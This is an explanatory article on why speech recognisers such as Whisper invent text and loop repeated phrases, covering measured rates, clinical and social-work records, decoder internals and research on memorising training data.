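The absolute rates are less certain than the trend. GPT-4o mini is given only text, so if the reference transcript leaves out something the speaker said, a correct output can look invented. This is a real risk because the annotators of the earnings calls often found the supplied transcripts wrong. GPT-4o mini also agreed with a human judge on only 60% of a set of badly transcribed clips, while two humans agreed with each other on 71%. Collections that differ in accent usually also differ in subject and microphone, so the correlation cannot show which of these causes the invented text.

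Newer recognisers built on large language models show a similar pattern at much lower rates. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) compares several of them on ordinary speech, Chinese dialects and code-switching, where a speaker mixes languages. Qwen3-Omni hallucinated on 0.007% of English clips and 1.778% of code-switched ones. Qwen3-ASR, a smaller specialised model, hallucinated on 0.014% and 0.345% respectively. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) gives identical figures for these models, so it does not appear to confirm them independently.

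Invented text is harder to assess in languages with little training data. On Zolkepli's test of 58 languages, large-v3 had a character error rate (the word error rate computed on characters) of about 1% for Spanish and 181% for Amharic. Only insertions can push the rate past 100%, so the Amharic output had at least 81 inserted characters for every 100 in the correct transcript. Invention or looping could produce these insertions, but so could writing Amharic in Latin letters, because each character in the Amharic script stands for a whole syllable.

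Smaller studies report failures among speakers whom recognisers often serve badly:

- *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (2025) examined ten of the worst transcripts of older Dutch speakers. Five were hallucinations, and two of those resembled video transcripts.
- *WhisperD* (2025) found that Whisper invented text when it could not make out a person with dementia, and wrote nothing at all when the voice was too quiet.
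- *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) describes a case in which the user's settings contributed. The researchers gave Whisper a written prompt to make it keep words such as "um", and it then inserted a sentence about a suitcase that had not appeared without the prompt.

### Hospitals, captions and social work

Invented text became a public issue in October 2024, when the Associated Press published an investigation titled *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two sources are not fully independent.

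Some developers told the reporters about much higher rates than 1%. One researcher found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These are anecdotes, but they do not necessarily conflict with the AphasiaBank result, because a meeting is much longer than a ten-second segment. If each segment independently has a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention in an hour is

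$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{360} \approx 0.99$$

Most of the investigation concerns medicine. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool from Nabla, which had adapted Whisper to transcribe and summarise medical appointments. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. OpenAI advised against using Whisper for decisions in which errors could have serious consequences.

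Nabla deletes the original audio, which it says protects patients' data. A clinician has to edit and approve each note, but nobody can later check the note against what the patient said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, criticised the practice for this reason.

Nabla responded in a blog post, reported by TechYes (2024), that the transcript does not go directly into the patient's record, and that a language model first checks each fact against the transcript and the patient's context. It also said that hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue" in 9 million appointments. That is weak evidence of safety, because a clinician may not notice a plausible invention and the recording no longer exists. Checking against the transcript also cannot catch a false statement in the transcript itself.

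Burke and Schellmann do not identify any patient harmed by an invented sentence. They quote a warning about misdiagnosis and note that medical confidentiality makes the effects on patients hard to study. Their example of an invented drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics", shows that Whisper can produce dangerous text, but not that anyone acted on it.

The evidence on captions has the same limit. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told the reporters that deaf and hard-of-hearing people have no way to identify fabrications in a caption. Koenecke and colleagues similarly describe what could happen if invented violence appeared in a court transcript, a prison phone log or the transcript of a job interview, but they do not report a case of this happening.

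The clearest reports of false information reaching official records come from British social work. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Christian charity, cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and states that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care and that official records have included false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Unlike the errors in the laboratory studies, these reached real records, where they could change how a social worker treats somebody. But the transcription tools also summarise conversations, and the briefing does not establish whether the recogniser or the summariser invented the warnings, or whether Whisper was involved.

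Public bodies have continued to adopt the technology. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists a transcription tool for the justice system and another for local councils among the projects in a British government programme. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that social workers were enthusiastic about the time they saved, but it called current approaches to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), Parker, who works at the institute, called for regulation, testing and guidance.

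## Why does the same phrase come out many times?

Whisper's decoder uses all the text it has produced so far as input when it predicts the next token. Each phrase it produces therefore becomes input for the rest of the transcript, and this feedback can cause the same phrase to be repeated dozens of times. The first occurrence may be invented or something the speaker actually said.

### Each copy makes the next more likely

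The clearest measurements of this effect come from models that only continue text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles and then gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and recorded the probability the model gave to every token in each copy.

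After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time, even in the random strings. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement.

The model may have learnt to copy earlier text. After "I love oranges. I love", it gives "oranges" a higher probability than it would after "I love" alone, because "oranges" followed the same two words earlier. Copying usually helps, because names and set phrases recur within an article. But whole sentences hardly ever recur back to back, and the rate in the Wikipedia training text was 0.02%. The model produced loops even though it had seen almost none in training, so a loop is not in itself a sign of memorised text.

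Sentences that were more probable at the start rose in probability faster and levelled off at a higher probability. This makes loops a particular risk when the software always picks the most probable token, because that method tends to produce highly probable sentences. In one example, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on artificial loops, with a penalty that lowered the probability of each successive copy. The model looped less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. Looping is therefore a learnt tendency that training can reduce.

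To see how fast the effect can grow, suppose that a decoder has just written a phrase for the first time and that another copy follows with probability 0.5. After two copies the probability is 0.9, and from the third copy onwards it is 0.99. If the probability *p* stayed fixed, the expected number of further copies would be

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Copies so far | Chance of another | Expected further copies if the chance stays fixed | Expected further copies if it rises as described |
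|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9 | 90 |
| 3 or more | 0.99 | 99 | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the bottom row up. After two copies, a third has a 0.9 chance of appearing and would be followed by 99 more on average, so the expected number of further copies is 0.9 × (1 + 99) = 90. After one copy, the same calculation gives 0.5 × (1 + 90) = 45.5.

Few transcripts would contain close to 45 further copies. The phrase appears once in half of cases and twice in another 5%. In the remaining 45%, the decoder writes a third copy and usually dozens more. A recogniser with this tendency would transcribe many clips without trouble and completely ruin a few.

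The example assumes that the software samples tokens according to their probabilities. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so a loop continues until a different token becomes more probable than the next one in the phrase or the decoder reaches its length limit.

Radford and colleagues found that Whisper looped more often when it chose only the most probable token at each step. Keeping five candidate transcripts in parallel reduced the problem. *CAST* (2026) describes a television captioning system that uses randomness instead. When the system detects a loop, it transcribes the whole window again at a range of temperatures, which often escapes the loop. In the example above, a new attempt has a 50% chance of stopping after the first copy, while a decoder already in the loop has only a 1% chance of stopping after each copy.

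Loops are uncommon in that system. In a test on 100 programmes, it flagged 55 of the 9,001 segments that reached the repair stage, or just under one per hour of audio.

Most phrases that Whisper invents for non-speech audio don't loop. Whisper large-v3 produced a run of six or more repeated tokens in only 0.8% of Zolkepli's 4,421 real recordings without detected speech. "Thank you for watching" normally closes a video, so the end-of-text token is probably much more likely to follow it than a second copy is.

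### How a loop passes from one window to the next

When Whisper moves to the next window of a long recording, the software can give it up to 224 tokens of the preceding text. If a four-token phrase repeats until the end of one window, 56 copies can fill that space, and the decoder has them all in its context before it writes the first word of the next window. If Whisper reinforces repeats as text models do, the phrase's probability is already close to its maximum when the new window begins.

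Faulty time marks can contribute to repetition by making the next window start in the wrong place. According to *Context-Aware Interleaved Batching for WhisperX* (2026), text from these misplaced windows often traps the model in a feedback loop that carries hallucinations into later windows.

Radford and colleagues limited this by passing text to the next window only if the decoder produced it at a temperature below 0.5. This excludes text from windows that needed several retries at higher temperatures, but a loop produced at temperature zero is still passed on if the software fails to detect it. They kept passing text between windows because it improved accuracy overall.

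*WhisperX* (2023), a modified version of Whisper, does not carry text over from one window to the next. A voice activity detector cuts the recording at pauses, and Whisper transcribes the pieces separately. This reduced the number of repeated five-word sequences, but punctuation, capital letters and the spelling of names often differ between pieces because Whisper transcribes each one without the earlier text.

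Some newer recognisers process a whole recording in one pass, so a loop can ruin much more of the transcript. *Murmur* (2026) tested one of them, VibeVoice-ASR, on several collections and found that it lost entire recordings to loops in 2% to 19% of runs. When the software divided the audio into chunks, a loop ruined only one chunk.

Text from an earlier window can explain how a loop spreads to later windows but not how the first loop starts, since Whisper also loops on clips that fit into a single window.

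### What happens inside the decoder

Glazer and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper large-v3 that control repetition. They collected 102 English and Japanese recordings on which the model tended to loop. Each of the decoder's 32 layers has three main parts: self-attention, which reads the text so far; cross-attention, which reads the audio; and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. For each part in each layer, the researchers either set the output to zero or replaced it with the output that the same part had produced for a clean recording without repetition.

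Replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and replacing it in layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward layers had no measurable effect.

Each decoder layer has 20 cross-attention heads, 640 in total, and each head assigns its own weights to the audio vectors. Changing only head 13 in layer 18 suppressed 78.1% of repetitions. The percentage cannot be a share of all 102 recordings, because no whole number out of 102 rounds to 78.1%, so it is unclear what total it was calculated from.

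The experiment is good evidence that cross-attention helps cause loops, because changing it made them disappear. It is weaker evidence for a cure, because Glazer and colleagues report whether the repetition stopped but not how accurate the new transcripts were. A decoder that receives activity from a different recording could stop looping and still write the wrong words.

Interfering with self-attention surprisingly had no effect on the loop. Earlier tokens can influence the next one only through self-attention, so if self-reinforcement drives the loop, the interference should have weakened it.

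Glazer and colleagues propose that cross-attention triggers a loop and self-attention then sustains it. In a repetitive transcript they examined, cross-attention output in layer 18 was strong at first and then declined, while self-attention output stayed high throughout. They suggest that the decoder first loses its link to the audio and then continues from its own text, at which point changing self-attention is too late to prevent the loop. These activity traces can't establish the order of cause and effect, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

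Another possible explanation is that self-attention copies earlier text in several layers, so the copying continues when self-attention is disabled in only one. The result therefore doesn't rule out self-reinforcement in Whisper.

The two accounts fit together if the audio normally prevents the decoder from copying itself. The next table combines them, using the same arithmetic as the earlier "white rice" and "white lice" example. The first column gives the chance of another copy based on the text alone. The other two give the chance when the decoder also uses audio that favours moving on to new words.

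| Text alone | With clear audio, 20 to 1 for moving on | With noisy audio, 3 to 1 for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The decoder will probably move on after one or two copies of a phrase if the audio is clear, but with noisy audio the second copy is enough to make a third likely. Once the text alone gives another copy a probability of 0.99, even clear audio is too weak to stop the repetition, so a loop that began in a noisy passage could continue into clear speech.

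Glazer and colleagues also produced loops without altering the decoder. They took recordings of people reading aloud in English, Spanish and Chinese, stopped the encoder early, and passed its unfinished output to the decoder. When they stopped the encoder between about layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that matched only the first few words of the speech. Loops began to appear when they stopped it at layer 27, and around layer 30 about 60% of the samples looped. The loops disappeared when all 32 layers ran. Incomplete information about the audio can therefore make the decoder loop even when the recording is clear.

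*Interpreting Catastrophic Failure Modes in OpenAI's Whisper*, a hackathon project by Rees, Hughes and Reid, had found something similar in November 2022. The project's code page, *Whisper Interpretability* (jplhughes, 2022), describes removing layers from a version of Whisper with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. The transcript stayed mostly correct with up to three decoder layers removed, but soon became unreadable beyond that. Removing eight encoder layers did little harm, but removing more than 15 led to repetition and junk text. Glazer and colleagues saw loops with far fewer encoder layers missing, so the two results differ on how much processing has to be lost before the text repeats.

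One of the hackathon's anonymous judges guessed that induction heads caused the repetition. These are self-attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The judge thought they could turn "brief hiccups" into long repeated sequences, and suggested finding out which heads mattered most. This was an early version of the self-reinforcement account. The head that Glazer and colleagues later identified attends to the audio, so it is not an induction head, but induction heads could still copy the phrase once a loop has started.

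### Which recognisers loop when sound is missing?

If loops depend on a decoder that reads its own text, recognisers without one should be almost free of them. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, a comparison of nine recognisers. In one test, they replaced 30% of each recording with zeros, in several chunks. The recordings came from Fair-Speech, which has about 26,470 short clips of people in the United States reading prompts. The recognisers always output the most probable token.

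The researchers then sorted the inserted words, which have no counterpart in the correct transcript, and counted how many belonged to loops. The table shows the results for seven of the recognisers.

| Recogniser | Design | Word error rate | Share of inserted words in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | CTC, does not read its own output | 58.9% | under 2% |
| Whisper-small | Encoder and decoder | 57.8% | 86% |
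| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder and decoder | 36.8% | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Language model, lightly compressed audio | 33.9% | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen | Language model, moderately compressed audio | 35.8% | 30% |
| Granite-Speech 2B and 8B | Language model, heavily compressed audio | 43.4% and 38.4% | 49–57% |

The smaller Qwen3-ASR model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also stayed below 4%.

Wav2vec2 and Whisper-small had almost the same error rate, but only Whisper-small produced long loops, so poor recognition is not enough to cause them. Most of wav2vec2's insertions were garbled fragments of what the speaker had said. *WhisperX* also found wav2vec2 much less prone to repetition than Whisper on ordinary long recordings.

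A decoder can take its own earlier output as input without looping much, as Qwen3-ASR does. The 1.7B version inserted 1,353 words, about 40 of them in loops, while Whisper-small inserted 51,797, roughly 44,500 of them in loops. Qwen3-ASR's decoder is a pretrained language model, so a decoder that strongly favours likely text does not necessarily repeat itself.

Ginjala and colleagues attribute the return of loops in Granite to its compression of the audio. Granite passes the encoder's output through a Q-former, a small network that condenses it into a much shorter list of vectors for the language model. This compression could remove the fine detail that shows which words the transcript has already covered. That would fit Glazer and colleagues' experiments, in which loops depended on how the decoder read the audio.

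But compression can't be the whole explanation. Whisper's encoder supplies a vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, yet Whisper-small looped more than any other model in the table. The language-model recognisers differ in their encoders and training data as well as in compression, and Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these influences. The language model alone is also an unlikely cause, because Canary and Qwen3-ASR use related language models but their looping differs by a factor of ten. To isolate the effect of compression, researchers would have to train the same recogniser several times, changing only the number of audio vectors.

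The pattern was similar when the researchers added silence instead of removing sound. Loops made up 57–60% of Whisper-small's insertions and 31–43% of Granite's, but less than 4% of Qwen3-ASR's.

Large-v3 looped less than Whisper-small on the damaged recordings but more on undamaged recordings of Indian-accented English. On 511 clips of the latter, large-v3 inserted 495 words, 213 of them in loops. Whisper-small inserted three words in loops, and the medium model inserted none. In one clip, the speaker said that an officer called Boyd was not always popular, and large-v3 repeatedly wrote "the 1st day of". A few such clips could account for most of the 213 words, because the software allowed up to 440 tokens per clip. The word error rate for this group was correspondingly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 44%.

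Extra silence changed which speakers were affected. When the researchers inserted silence equal to 75% of each clip's duration, large-v3's insertion rate fell from 9.6% to 2.6% for Indian-accented speech but rose from 0.8% to 22.1% for speakers from England. So accent or noise level alone doesn't determine whether the model will loop. If self-reinforcement works in Whisper as it does in text models, even a small change in the audio could determine whether a phrase appears a second time, and therefore whether the whole transcript fails.

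### Speech with a known number of repeats

People repeat themselves, so a recogniser has to distinguish real repetition from a loop. Glazer and colleagues observed that when a speaker said "hey" ten times, Whisper could write it hundreds of times. The first few copies correctly transcribe the repeated speech, but they may then make further copies more likely.

Zolkepli measured the problem with 1,440 clips in which a word or other unit occurred a known number of times, and divided the count in each transcript by the count in the audio. A ratio of 1 is correct, and a higher ratio means the model added copies.

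The 95th percentile of the ratio of copies written to copies spoken was 1.00 for large-v3 and 18.3 for turbo. Large-v3 added no copies in at least 95% of the clips, while turbo wrote at least 18 times as many copies as were spoken in about one clip in 20. For a word spoken six times, a ratio of 18.3 means about 110 copies. Zolkepli switched off retries at higher temperatures, and those retries might have corrected some of these transcripts.

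Turbo also looped more on ordinary read speech in 58 languages, in 4.7% of clips compared with 0.9% for large-v3. This may be because its shallower decoder is worse at keeping track of repeated sounds, or it may be because of its further training. Turbo has only four decoder layers, so loops can occur without the parts that Glazer and colleagues found in layers 18 and 23.

Large-v3 can still get the number of copies wrong by leaving some out, which the 95th percentile of 1.00 doesn't measure. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested it on copies of synthetic utterances joined with a quarter of a second of silence between them. Large-v3 returned no transcript in 60 of 108 trials, and in the other 48 it typically wrote only a quarter of the copies. A version of wav2vec2 recovered the right number in the typical trial.

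Large-v3 stopped early even though its context already held several copies of the phrase and the audio contained more. This is hard to explain with the simplest form of the self-reinforcement account. The decoder must also have learnt when to end a transcript, and that tendency can outweigh the rising probability of another copy. The same model may therefore repeat a phrase too many times for one recording and too few for another.

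Another possible explanation is that each repeat moves the decoder's internal state closer to a fixed point, as a ball in a bowl settles at the bottom. Successive states eventually become too similar to record how many copies the model has produced. *From Dispersion to Attraction* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) develops a theory of this kind for hallucination in Whisper and reports that measurements on several model sizes supported it.

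Borodin and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, then tested the idea in text-to-speech models, which also loop and lose count when the text repeats. They estimated the factor by which the largest difference between two nearby states changes from one repeat to the next. A factor below 1 would bring the states together, but it ranged from 21 to 348 across five models, so the states moved apart in every test item.

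On repeated text, the models produced new states at a median of 46% of the rate for varied text of the same length, but they never settled into one state. This rules out the fixed-point account for those models. The account could still apply to Whisper, which turns speech into text rather than the reverse, but it now has less support.

A sound that makes one model loop often doesn't make another loop. Zolkepli ran turbo, which was derived from large-v3, on the recordings that had made large-v3 loop, and it looped on only 17.2% of them. Recordings chosen because they made one model loop are therefore a poor test of another, and may make the second model look safer than it is.

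## What would it mean for memorised training data to be the cause?

Whisper could transcribe a silent clip as "Thanks for watching" for at least three reasons, and people tend to call all of them memorisation.

The model may have memorised training data in the strict sense, meaning that it has stored a particular example, such as the transcript of one video, and is reproducing it word for word.

The model may instead have learnt a general rule from caption noise, which is caption text that nobody speaks in the audio, such as a subtitler's credit over closing music. A model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn to associate music or silence with closing credits. Aparin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Nobody curated Whisper's training data by hand, so clips without speech may have come with arbitrary text, and the model may have learnt a false link between non-speech sounds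 and fluent sentences.

The model may instead have no special response to silence and fall back on its language prior, which favours phrases common in transcripts generally. Zolkepli explains the failure this way.

### What each explanation predicts

Here is an invented example of how the caption rule differs from the language prior. A model trains on 1,000 windows, of which 980 contain speech and 20 contain only music but still have a caption. "Thanks for watching" is the transcript of two speech windows and eight music windows. It therefore makes up 1% of all transcripts (10 of 1,000) but 40% of the transcripts for music (8 of 20).

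A decoder that used only its language prior would give the phrase a probability of 1% whatever the audio contained, while one that had learnt the caption rule would give it 40% when the audio was music. If OpenAI deleted the eight faulty pairs, the language prior would still give the phrase 0.2%, but the training data would no longer connect it with music.

| | Stored example | Caption rule | Language prior |
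|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | An exact copy, including odd details such as a name or web link | Typical closing credits | Common phrases, or new sentences made of common word sequences |
| Rarity in the training data | Can be very rare | Common over music and silence, perhaps rare in speech | Common in transcripts overall |
| Audio that triggers it | Audio that resembles the original recording | Music or silence in general | Any audio with little usable speech |
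| Effect of removing training examples | Removing one video and its copies ends the output | Removing one pair does little, but removing all captions over non-speech audio ends the output | Removing one phrase lets the next most common one take its place |

The language prior alone can't explain Whisper's output. If the audio had no influence, a decoder that always picked the most probable token would produce the same text for every non-speech clip. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper this way and got 41,231 different transcripts.

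The explanations can also combine. If a model outputs a real subtitler's name for many unrelated pieces of music, it has probably both learnt that credits go with music and memorised the name, since the general rule alone wouldn't provide it.

### When does a text count as memorised?

Privacy researchers have developed precise definitions, because a language model that has stored somebody's phone number may reveal it to a stranger. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, call a string *s* of *N* tokens extractable if there is some prefix *c* after which *s* is the model's most probable continuation:

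$$s = \arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

Here *f* is the probability the model gives to a continuation. The string counts as *k*-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* training examples. The smaller *k* is, the harder it is to explain the output as general knowledge. The researchers checked 1,800 outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that more than 600 contained verbatim training text, some of which appeared in only one training document.

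For Whisper, the audio takes the place of the prefix. "Thanks for watching" is then extractable, because Whisper produces it from clips without speech. But the phrase presumably appears in a great many video transcripts, so it meets the second definition only for a very large *k*, as the spelling of a common word would. A credit naming someone who subtitled only a few videos would be far stronger evidence of memorisation.

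Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, use a stricter test. They prompt a model with the *k* tokens that come before a passage in its training data, and count the passage as extractable only if the model completes it exactly. A model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the test passages from its own training data. As a control, they tested GPT-2, which is about the same size but had trained on different data, on the same passages. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases.

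A model can complete some text exactly without having memorised it. A control for Whisper would be a recogniser trained without video captions. If it also transcribed noise as "thank you", memorised captions would not be needed to explain the phrase.

Longer prompts also drew out more memorised text. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Passages that appeared more often in the training data were also easier to extract. A silent clip gives a speech recogniser very little specific information, so any memorised transcripts it triggers are likely to be ones that appeared many times in the training data.

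Even an exact match with training text can mislead, because a model can reproduce a text perfectly by continuing an obvious pattern, such as rising numbers or one repeated word, even if the text never appeared in training. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) separates such patterns from text with at least six copies in the training data and from rarer text, which made up 11% of what the largest model had memorised. A long loop is therefore weak evidence that a model stored the text, even if some training transcript contains the same loop.

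### Measuring traces too weak to appear in the output

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wanted to detect what they call unintended memorisation: the storage of training data that is irrelevant to the task and can't improve accuracy. They insert a random sequence, known as a canary, into the training data. After training, they rank the canary by probability among all the sequences they could have inserted instead. With *R* for the set of candidates, the canary's exposure is

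$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

In one experiment, the canary was "The random number is 281265017". Nine random digits allow a billion candidates, and the trained model gave the canary a higher probability than any other. Its rank was 1 and its exposure was

$$\log_2(10^9) - \log_2(1) \approx 29.9$$

which is the maximum for a billion candidates. At rank 1,000 the exposure would have been 19.9, and halfway down the list it would have been 1.

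High exposure does not mean that the model will generate the text. In this experiment, the canary began with 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so always choosing the most probable digit would have produced a different number. Similarly, a caption could leave a measurable trace in Whisper's weights and still never appear when Whisper transcribes silence. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure to find slight traces of memorisation in models whose generated text shows none.

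### Planting sped-up speech in the training data

Exposure is harder to measure in a speech recogniser, because a good one can correctly transcribe even sentences it hasn't memorised. In *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023) first planted synthetic recordings of seven random words, spoken at normal speed, in the training data. They ranked each one by character error rate against 20,000 similar recordings that the model had never trained on. Exposure was low, because the model transcribed the unfamiliar recordings about as well as the planted ones.

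They then made the synthetic voice speak four times faster. A recogniser that had never trained on such fast speech got nearly every character wrong, so a model could transcribe a planted recording accurately only if it had memorised it. Models trained on the planted recordings transcribed them accurately but failed on other speech at the same speed. In the larger model, with 600 million parameters, recordings planted 16 times almost always reached the maximum exposure of log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3.

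*Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (Wang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, found measurable memorisation of recordings inserted into the training data only once. These recordings had an average exposure of 4.8, so such a recording typically ranked in the top 3.6% of the comparison set (1/2^4.8), or around rank 720 among 20,000 recordings. Eight insertions raised the average to 13.2.

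"Once" refers to the number of copies in the training data, but the model was trained on each copy many times. Training ran for 20,000 steps with 512 recordings per step, or about 10 million in all. LibriSpeech has roughly 280,000 recordings, so each came up about 36 times. Radford and colleagues trained the original Whisper models for only two to three passes over their data, so a caption that appeared in a single video was much less likely to be memorised. A caption with thousands of copies would still have come up thousands of times.

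These audits show that a large recogniser can store the link between one peculiar sound and one arbitrary transcript. They do not show that silence can trigger the transcript, because the researchers always played the planted recording and never tested silence or music. Whisper's behaviour also differs from what they measured, because it outputs "thank you" for tens of thousands of unrelated sounds, whereas each planted transcript was paired with a single sound.

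The recognisers in the audits also differ from Whisper in design, as they do not take their earlier output as input. The 2024 study also tried limiting how much the few recordings on each processor could change the weights at each training step. With this limit, exposure stayed at 1.0 for up to four insertions. The model wrote nothing for the sped-up recordings, so a recogniser that can't understand a sound does not always invent text.

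### Silence in place of a name

A privacy attack that uses silence comes closer to Whisper's failure. Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, took LibriSpeech recordings in which the word "mister" comes before a name, and replaced the name with silence or noise. They then ran the altered recordings through a recogniser trained on the originals. Given "mister", a silent gap and "was somehow", for example, the recogniser might fill the gap with "havisham", a name from elsewhere in the training data.

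With silence in the gap, the recogniser wrote the correct name for 11.8% of recordings and some name from the training data for 55.2%. On 111 recordings that it had not trained on, it still wrote some name for 49.1%, but got the right one only once. The language prior is therefore enough to put a name after "mister", even if the recogniser has not stored the recording. But to get the name right for 11.8% of recordings, it must have learnt something from those recordings or from others by the same reader.

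The researchers also changed the training data. In one version, they deleted names that followed titles such as "mister" in the transcripts and replaced the matching audio with silence. In another, called Word Dropout, they did the same to one random word per recording.

| Training data | Correct name, silent gap | Some name, silent gap | Some name, noise in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.8% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
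| Names removed | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| One random word removed per recording | 0.1% | 1.0% | 56.4% |

The last row is the most informative for Whisper. Nearly all the names were still in the training data, yet the recogniser stopped inventing them over silence. It had learnt from its training pairs to output no text for silence, but it still inserted names when the gap contained music or café noise. A recogniser could presumably learn from noisy captions, in the same way, to output closing credits for silence.

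Removing the names also stopped the invention under noise, so the presence of the text mattered too. But this change also trained the recogniser to expect a gap after "mister", so it is hard to attribute the result to the removal alone.

Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, removed names from the training data without adding silence. They first trained an encoder on audio alone, then taught it to transcribe using recordings that contained no names following a title. When noise replaced the name, the recogniser recovered the correct one for about 1.6% of the recordings in the encoder's training data. That fell to at most 0.3% when the researchers also left recordings with such names out of the encoder's training. The recogniser still filled the gap with a name, right or wrong, almost as often as before, at a rate of 10–12%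 compared with 11–14%.

In both studies, speech surrounds the gap, and the word "mister" is usually followed by a name. A fully silent clip gives the decoder no such cue, so these results can't be applied directly to the output "Thanks for watching".

### Evidence from machine translation

Like speech recognisers, machine translation models turn an input into fluent text one token at a time, and they also invent sentences. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) traces two kinds of invented text to two different causes.

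They first looked at translations that went wrong after a tiny change to the input. To find out which examples a model had memorised, they trained ten German-to-English models on random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. An example's memorisation value is the average quality of its translation by models that trained on it, minus the average quality by models that did not:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \notin S]$$

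Here *S* is the training subset and *M* is the quality score for example *i*. A value near zero means the model could translate the sentence without having seen it. The researchers then put a common word in front of each input. Of the 100 most memorised examples, 51 produced a completely different translation for at least one such word, compared with one of 100 random examples. The gap was smaller when the quality score counted only perfect translations, with figures of 8 and 4.

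The comparison links the failure to memorised inputs, but it did not test whether the invented translations were copied from training text. A memorised recording could therefore make a recogniser prone to failure without being the source of the words the recogniser invents.

They tested whether faulty training pairs cause a model to invent text when the input is unchanged. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs in four patterns, training a separate model on each pattern, and examined the translations of 21 sentences by hand. Frieske and Shi later repeated the design with a speech recogniser trained on 360 hours of LibriSpeech. The second column below gives a comparable fault in video captions.

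| Mismatched pairs | Comparable caption fault | Translation, German to English | Speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many inputs, a few repeated texts | One credit over many pieces of music | Exact copies of training text for 8 of 21 | Mostly copies of the repeated transcripts |
| A few repeated inputs, many texts | One jingle with many captions | Loops for 16 of 21 | Little change |
| Many inputs, many texts | Captions attached to the wrong videos | Invented text for 7 of 21, none copied | New invented text, seldom copied |
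| A few pairs, each repeated | Many copies of one badly captioned video | All 21 faulty pairs reproduced | More loops |

The model without added noise invented no text for the 21 sentences. Its overall translation quality was about the same as that of the models with added noise, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the damage.

The first row most closely matches the caption rule. None of the 21 inputs had been in that model's training data, yet for 8 of them it produced a sentence it had stored. Each of those sentences had about 1,000 mismatched copies, so removing one pair would have made little difference. The effect was weaker from English to German, where only 2 of 21 outputs were copies.

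In the speech version, this pattern raised the word error rate on clean recordings from 7.3% to 16.8%. Whisper, however, rarely writes credits over clear speech. The difference may come from the audio in the faulty pairs. Frieske and Shi attached the repeated transcripts to ordinary speech, so nothing in the sound distinguished faulty pairs from correct ones. Music and silence are easy to distinguish from speech, so a model could learn to write credits only for them. This is an inference, because neither study attached captions to music or silence.

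The third row makes the source of an invented phrase harder to trace. Frieske and Shi compared the recogniser's inventions with its training transcripts and found little similarity, apart from an occasional name or term. Adding a second of random noise to the start of a recording made this recogniser invent text more often. Caption noise can thus cause a recogniser to invent sentences that appear in no caption, such as the many that Whisper produced only once in experiments by Barański and colleagues. Faulty training pairs could therefore still be the cause of an invented sentence even if a search of the training data doesn't find it.

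The two studies disagree about what causes loops. In translation, loops came from training on the same input paired with different texts, while in speech recognition they came from repeating the same input and text together. Twenty-one test sentences is also a very small sample, and both teams used models far smaller than Whisper large-v3.

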